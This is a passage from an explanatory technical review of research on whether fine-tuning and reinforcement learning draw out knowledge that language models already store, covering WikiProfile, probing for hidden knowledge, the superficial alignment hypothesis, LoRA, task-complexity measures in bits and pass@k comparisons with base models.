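A developer may not have to give up so many true claims. Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to the OLMo 3 7B base model, and 47.3% of its claims in biographies were true, up from 37.3% with the original answers. The Allen Institute's released version of OLMo 3 went through SFT on other data, preference training and reinforcement learning. It reached 51.8% and made 4,860 true claims, compared with 3,730 for the Recall Rewrite model. It also refused 229 of the 500 requests, while the Recall Rewrite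 model refused 120, so the biographies it did write were much fuller. The Recall Rewrite model did better on WildHalu, where 82.7% of its claims were true, compared with 78.5% for the released model. Nobody has tested whether starting the later stages from matched SFT data would combine the two gains.

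## How much unexpressed knowledge is there to draw out?

The methods for matching data to the model's existing knowledge added almost no true claims, but that doesn't show there was no more knowledge to draw out. If fine-tuning only draws out knowledge, it can reach at most the facts the model has stored, which may be far more than appear in its answers. Estimating the difference requires a test that distinguishes facts the model never learned from facts it learned but can't recall.

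### Five profiles

Calderon and colleagues built such a test, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and ran it on 13 models. A model *encodes* the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk if it can name the club after reading the passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two asking for the band. The model answers each encoding task and each question eight times, and more than half of the answers the grader can mark must be right. Models do the encoding tasks without reasoning first, but attempt the four questions both with and without reasoning. The results put each fact into one of five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each.

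| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions at once | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with reasoning | Completes the passage, but needs to reason to answer all four | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage, but fails a question even after reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
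| Inference without encoding | Can't complete the passage, but works out the answers, for example from what it knows of Manchester clubs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Can't complete the passage or answer all four questions | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

The strongest models tested encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of such facts by reasoning, but less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Google and OpenAI had already post-trained Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, so these failures remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

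Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family stored more facts and recalled a larger share of what they had stored. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, and direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts to 47%. Recall failures also rose, from 13% of all facts to 32%, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. But a model that has stored more facts also has more it can fail to recall. A small model therefore has a larger share of its stored knowledge left to draw out, but much less of it in total.

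### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For this model and these facts, rarity reduced recall more than it reduced encoding, so a developer who sees wrong answers about obscure subjects can't assume the model lacks the facts.

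Most of the models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the passage presented the fact. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse. A simpler explanation is that when Oasis is listed among four bands, a model can check each one for an association with the Boardwalk, which requires only the link from band to club. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model list some Manchester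 bands and check them. If so, the model lacks the reverse link and fine-tuning can't elicit it, though fine-tuning could teach the model to search for the answer this way.

### Does the test exaggerate the gap?

The test for encoding is much easier to pass than the test for knowledge. In the encoding test, the model sees a passage, typically about 100 words long, that names the subject and gives related facts but omits the answer. It passes if it succeeds on either of two tasks. In the knowledge test, the model gets no such help and must succeed on all four questions.

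These rules would produce a gap even for a model with no particular trouble recalling facts. Suppose it had a 90% chance of passing any task, with or without the passage, and that the results were independent. It would encode

$$1 - (1-0.9)^2 = 99\%$$

of the facts and know only

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

Results for the same fact aren't independent, so this overstates the effect, but GPT-5's figures show that it is large. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded when it had to answer all four questions. If only the two direct questions counted, that figure would be 82.9%, and the share it failed to recall would fall from about 35% to 17%. The reversed questions are a fair test of whether a model can use a fact freely, but the encoding test doesn't check whether the model has stored the link in that direction. For example, the passage about Oasis names the band, and the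 model has to supply the club.

Other choices matter less. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording and more conversational ones. The strongest models still encoded almost all the facts when they had to get nearly every answer right instead of a majority. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts they judged hard to guess from the passage. Running the same test on invented subjects would show how often a model can guess anyway.

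### Facts that aren't in Wikipedia

The high encoding rates also depend on which facts were tested. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that even small models were likely to have stored, and discarded any whose questions were ambiguous or had several possible answers. Even their rare facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in pre-training data. A hospital's internal guidelines were probably never in that data, and events after its cutoff date can't be. Specialist facts fall somewhere between these cases and Wikipedia facts, but WikiProfile doesn't show how many of them models encode.

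A harder test gives some idea of how much the choice of facts matters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash encoded 91% of the WikiProfile facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. It answered 20.6% correctly without reasoning and 27.9% with it. SimpleQA-Verified doesn't separately test whether a fact is stored, so we can't tell how many of the other answers the model lacked and how many it had stored but failed to recall. Fine-tuning for better recall could help with the stored answers. To supply the missing ones, a developer would need to train the model on documents that contain the facts or give it a search tool.

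### Answers a model recognises but never gives

WikiProfile judges a model only by its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for knowledge in the internal states of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it hadn't come up, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

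$$K = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe trained on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score tested.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores.

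| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

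The model gave "BMW" a probability of about three-quarters and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but its activations contained enough information to rank both right answers first.

The probe ranked answers better than any external score did for all three models and all four question types. Its advantage averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models of similar size. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

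For a developer, the effect on accuracy is more useful than the ranking score. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. Access to this hidden knowledge would let the models answer about 50% more questions correctly, but they would still get about two-thirds wrong. A better probe might find more. The 32.0% figure has the same limit as the multiple-choice questions, since recognizing a supplied answer is easier than producing it. No probe can find a link between the B58 and Volvo if the model never stored one.

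### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

*Thinking to Recall* examines why reasoning would help a model answer questions that need no working out, such as where a band first played. Gekhman and colleagues tested models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k on both question sets for all three models, and the advantage often grew as $k$ rose towards 100. This suggests that reasoning brings up answers the model would hardly ever give without it. Multi-step questions benefited no more than simple ones, although only about a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions were multi-step.

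Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Writing the phrase only once helped less. On SimpleQA-Verified, lengthening the filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens, then lowered it.

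The content of the reasoning also helps, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right answer, Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the facts from its reasoning into the prompt, leaving out any that gave the answer away. The model again answered correctly. When filler of the same length replaced the facts, it named the seventh king. Across the question sets, adding such facts to the prompt produced most of the improvement in pass@k that reasoning had produced.

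This way of recalling an answer is less reliable when the model recalls false facts along the way. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. If the model never stored the answer, recalling related facts can at best help it make a good guess.

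Training affects how well a model uses reasoning to recall what it knows. In WikiProfile, models trained to reason answered correctly more consistently when they did so. Gemma 3 models, which hadn't been trained to reason, were more likely to answer correctly at least once across repeated attempts when prompted to reason, but less likely to answer correctly every time. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that even trained models don't reason about trivia as well as they can unless the prompt tells them to think step by step. They found that reinforcement learning can teach models to reason better about trivia.

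### Training for recall

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall without reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions immediately, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training, so the models couldn't improve by memorising answers. The table shows the three models' average accuracy in per cent. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google.

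| Test | Before training | SFT on the correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The gains seem to come from drawing out knowledge the models already had. On Natural Questions, one or two answers from a trained model were about as likely to include the right one as 16 or 32 from an untrained model. With 256 answers each, the difference mostly disappeared. Training was also much more likely to fix an error if the untrained model sometimes gave the right answer. The trained model got about 52% of questions right where the untrained model had been right in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, and 6% to 13% where none of the samples had been right. Training brought no improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started with almost no right answers.

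This matters for choosing training data, because a SliCK-style probe would class a question the model never answers correctly in 128 samples as Unknown, and boundary training would then teach the model to answer "I don't know". The 6% to 13% suggests that the model can recall some of these facts, though apparently not most. Such questions were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Unlike in SFT, the model has to find the answer itself, and training then strengthens whatever it did to find it.

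This experiment gives no reward for abstaining. By Kang and colleagues' reasoning, a model trained this way should learn to guess when it can't recall an answer, so some of the gain may come from answering questions it would previously have declined.

### When fine-tuning makes the answers worse

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at expressing what it represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, mainly on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock measured the answers with $d'$, which is 0 when a judge can't tell two classes apart, rises as the judge separates them better, and is negative when the judge tends to rank them in the wrong order.

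Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers often had a $d'$ near or below zero, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. For Gemma 3 12B's answers about the textbook summaries, it fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Laubrock traced the drop on these summaries stage by stage in two models, and in both it happened during SFT.

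This shows that post-training can weaken the connection between what a model represents and what it answers. It isn't a loss of stored facts, because all the evidence is in the text in front of the model, and a simple word-counting classifier did as well as the probes. In another task, post-training strengthened the connection. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and probes could tell true from false almost perfectly before and after post-training. SFT raised the $d'$ of OLMo 2's answers from 0.80 to 3.36. For Apertus, a Swiss open model, it rose from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could record.

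The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the SFT data for both models and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. Adding the articles raised $d'$ from −0.30 to 4.28 on other news and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries. It lowered $d'$ from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat. A small amount of data can therefore teach a model to use information it already represents, but the training may not help on a different kind of text, and may even make performance worse.

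Laubrock's results suggest a limit on how much this kind of training could improve a model's judgement of ordinary factual statements. When OLMo 2's base model judged simple claims on varied subjects, its answers had a $d'$ of 1.79, and the probe reached only 2.15. After post-training, the model's answers scored 1.84. Its answers to claims it is given therefore already use most of the information the probe can find. In the other studies, the unexpressed knowledge is mainly answers that models can recognise but fail to produce, so training models to recall answers could help more than training them to judge statements. The model would probably have to learn more facts for the probe's score to rise much further.

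## How little fine-tuning is enough, and what that shows

If a base model already has most of what a good assistant needs, a little fine-tuning should be enough to bring it out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Whether the evidence supports this hypothesis depends on what the fine-tuning is meant to achieve.

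### The evidence from 2023

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200, and drew 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of the leading systems of April 2023. The workers judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46% and Bard's 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

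More examples of the same kind didn't help. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers left ChatGPT's ratings of its replies flat. But adding just 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45% to 76%.

These ratings show which replies people and ChatGPT liked, but not whether LIMA's factual claims were true or how well it solved problems with one right answer.

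In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model can learn ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge or skills. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, the practice Schulman had warned about. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, however many replies they trained on. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, one model copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a numbered list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

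Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. Training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark greatly improved accuracy on that benchmark. The experiment doesn't show whether the training added facts or made ones the model already stored easier to recall.

Later that year, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined which tokens tuning changes. Lin and colleagues had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, write a reply by always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's choice. Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words of style or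 caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In one reply, the answer "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all the base model's first choice. Lin and colleagues also found that a fixed prompt with three well-styled examples let some base models match or beat tuned models without any fine-tuning.

Counting tokens gives each one the same weight, though. In a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may decide whether the answer is right. The base model also gets help at every position, because it predicts each token from what the tuned model has written so far. Once the first line is there, the base model may complete a solution using a method it would never have produced on its own.

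### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The formula gives an accuracy of 35.5% after 100 examples, 48.0% after 1,000 and 62.4% after all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/7.66} \approx 1.09$. In coding, where $b = 23.43$, doubling multiplies it by only 1.03, so the same formula describes both large and very small gains. Accuracy must eventually grow more slowly than the formula predicts, since the formula reaches 100% in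 mathematics at about 280,000 examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

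GPT-4o also sorted the models' errors by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. The later drop doesn't prove that the extra examples taught a new ability, because a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten can improve a great deal by becoming more reliable at something it could already do.

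Their test of new facts is harder to explain that way. They collected 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One was about the event itself, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other combined it with an older fact, such as who that artist's father is. They trained models on the direct questions only, with a statement of the event in each target answer. On the combined questions, the base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, and the score of a model already trained on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. The models had learned some of the events well enough to use them in questions they hadn't seen.

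Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. But the model without that practice gained almost as much from learning the events (25 points against 28), so the practised model's advantage mostly existed beforehand. Raghavendra and colleagues also restate Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis as saying that models learn their knowledge "entirely" in pre-training. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and teaching a model about a hundred news events after pre-training doesn't refute that.

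### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

How much fine-tuning changes a model's knowledge depends partly on how much of the model it can change. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

The *rank* $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%.

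Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, repeated the token comparison for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA mainly changed how each sentence began and left the rest close to what the base model would write. Full fine-tuning changed predictions throughout the sentence and made answers less accurate, often because the model copied words from training examples on similar subjects. However, Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, five times what Zhou and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The higher rate may have exaggerated the damage.

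In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or on much smaller sets of instruction examples. These are the best scores, in per cent, on a coding test and on GSM8K.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4 | 26.3 |
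| Code, instruction examples | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Mathematics, instruction examples | 63.4 | 64.2 |

LoRA matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning when trained on instruction examples, although for coding it needed a much higher rank than most developers use. It fell behind when trained on raw text, and the gap widened with more data. LoRA also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities after training on code. After training on the raw code text, the model averaged 61.7% on three general tests with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. The two methods hardly differed in how much they preserved after training on mathematics.

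Size may not be LoRA's only limitation. Sawada and Goyal (2026) found in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* that adapters often use much less than their available rank.

### Counting fine-tuning in bits

Supporters of the hypothesis have pointed to small datasets, small adapters and short prompts, which are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all three into one unit, the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

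$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same quantity when the program may use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

The hypothesis then becomes a claim that, for many tasks people care about, the first length is large and the second is small.

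Suppose the task is to name the capitals of 200 countries, with a target of 90%. Without a model, the program needs a table of 180 countries and capitals. At 20 bytes per entry, plus 100 bytes of code, that comes to

$$180 \times 20 + 100 = 3{,}700 \text{ bytes}.$$

Now give the program a model that knows 170 of the capitals. It can ask the model about those and needs a table for only ten others:

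$$10 \times 20 + 100 = 300 \text{ bytes}.$$

Using the model saves 3,400 bytes. For a target of 85%, the program could be 100 bytes of code that queries the model. For 100%, it would need 700 bytes. Because the required length depends on the target, we can't say whether adaptation is superficial without specifying a score. The 300-byte program draws 170 capitals out of the model and adds ten more.

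Nobody can compute the shortest program for a real task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore build programs that work and measure their length, which gives an upper limit. Their programs contain one of three things:

- a prompt with a few worked examples
- a compressed set of training examples, with code that fine-tunes the model on them
- the weights of a trained adapter, or of a whole fine-tuned model

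The code of standard Python libraries doesn't count. The model itself compresses the prompts and training examples, so a token to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Data that correct the model therefore take more bits than data that match what it already knows.

### Kilobytes, megabytes and gigabytes

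The experiments used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and two sizes of Olmo 3, all before post-training. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation and the instruction-following test IFEval. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Model and task | Score without adaptation | Program length | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | at most 29.6% | 0.5 kB | 72.2% |
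| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | at most 29.6% | about 150 kB | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 22.6 BLEU | 0.5 kB | 34.4 BLEU |
| All three, instruction following | – | just over 1.25 MB | their best |
| SmolLM3, mathematics | at most 29.6% | about 6.2 GB | 58.4%, its best |

The shortest programs give the model less than half a kilobyte of information about the task. The program for mathematics is 4,358 bits long, but if it uses a prompt, as most of the shortest ones do, the Python script takes up 3,704 of those bits, leaving about 650 for the examples.

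The first two rows also reconcile much of the evidence on each side. A program of half a kilobyte gives Olmo 3 32B most of the improvement, and one about 275 times as long adds six points. Zhou and colleagues were looking at the steep start of such a curve, and Raghavendra and colleagues at the slow climb that follows.

The gigabyte figure is probably much too high. SmolLM3's weights take about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so this program evidently contains the whole fine-tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their mathematics training set at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly should produce the same weights, so reaching the score may require megabytes of information at most.

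A poor method can make an adaptation look larger than it is. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if it could be gained by retraining a model's output layer. Such retraining wasn't enough for mathematics, and they concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is more than superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same method to Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs for adapting the model were neither short nor accurate. Other methods produced shorter programs that scored higher, so the failure of output-layer training doesn't show that the task needs much new information.

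### What post-training changed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models with random, pre-trained and post-trained weights. The best program for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% in mathematics with random weights and 67.6% with pre-trained weights.

After post-training, the models needed a much shorter program to reach good scores. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for its best score in mathematics and about 3 megabytes for its best in instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the scores. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect could be due to the post-training data, which included material for these two tests for both models. Their pre-trained checkpoints also seem to date from before mid-training (3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3), so some of the change may have happened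 during that stage.

Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics, and no program in the study raised the pre-trained model's score that high. The later training may have added the ability behind the extra 24 points, or the pre-trained model may already have had it and needed a better program to bring it out.

### Why a short program can unlock a large ability

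A short program can have a large effect by selecting which of a model's abilities it uses. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the example of a model prompted with "What is 2 + 2?". It could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply the user wants. If a model had 1,024 equally likely ways of handling a prompt, choosing one would take $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits, however much skill the chosen one required.

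Experiments with very small updates fit this account. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned one. So few parameters can store only a little information. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random tokens and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate 3.6 bits per parameter for whole models. At Tan and colleagues' rate, 100 parameters could store 200 to 340 bits, enough for roughly 13 to 22 birth dates in a known century at about 15 bits each. A large improvement on problems the model hasn't seen must therefore come mostly from what was already in the other weights.

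But a program that is small compared with pre-training can still hold a lot of information, so its length alone doesn't show that it adds nothing. The 150-kilobyte program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% is 1.2 million bits long, which in principle is enough to store nearly 80,000 birth dates, not counting whatever links each date to a name.

A very short program can also add an ability that a model lacks. For example, a language model may be unable to multiply two 50-digit numbers, but one line of Python can do it. Under the definition, this ability doesn't count as already being in the model, because the task is just as simple without the model. A short program therefore shows that a model already contained an ability only if the task would need a long program without the model.

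Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure that second length. Starting from random weights, their methods scored 1.1% on school mathematics and failed to find a short program, which makes it plausible that a long one is needed but doesn't prove it. Their results are strong evidence that pre-training supplies most of what a model needs for these three tasks, but they don't set a limit on what a longer program or better training data could add.

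If a base model has no information about 1,000 strangers' birth dates, supplying them takes about 15,000 bits, however capable the model is. Fine-tuning can still teach such arbitrary facts, as the experiment with news events suggests, but the program has to grow with every fact it adds.

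## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Supervised fine-tuning can add whatever its examples contain. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns only from its own attempts, so it is less obvious how RL could add an ability the model lacked.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem that Gao found in imitation, because it rewards only solutions that the model could produce itself. For the same reason, rewards for abstaining can teach a particular model to abstain where its own knowledge is lacking.

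The drawback is that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and a checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out,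 the problems that most call for new ways of reasoning are therefore the ones that give no signal. Even when a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, only about one group of eight in 13 contains a right answer.

RL is therefore well suited to making existing successes more frequent. If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for RL too, it does little else.

### Counting successes over many attempts

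Accuracy on a single attempt can't settle the matter, because a model that solves a problem 60% of the time after training may have started at 1% or at zero. Researchers therefore compare models by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a $p = 1\%$ chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a $1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$ chance of solving it at least once in $k = 256$ attempts.

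To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample $n$ attempts, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 50\%$. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the trained model should lead at $k = 1$ and the base model should catch up as $k$ grows. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should keep some of its lead even at large $k$.

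### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics. The RL versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Coding and visual mathematics problems showed a similar pattern, although those comparisons usually started from an instruction-tuned model.

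They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition set Omni-MATH, and measured it along the way. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

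RL training more than quadrupled the model's accuracy on the training problems but slightly reduced the number it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems, the same base model solved 23 within its allotted attempts. A version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RL methods can achieve.

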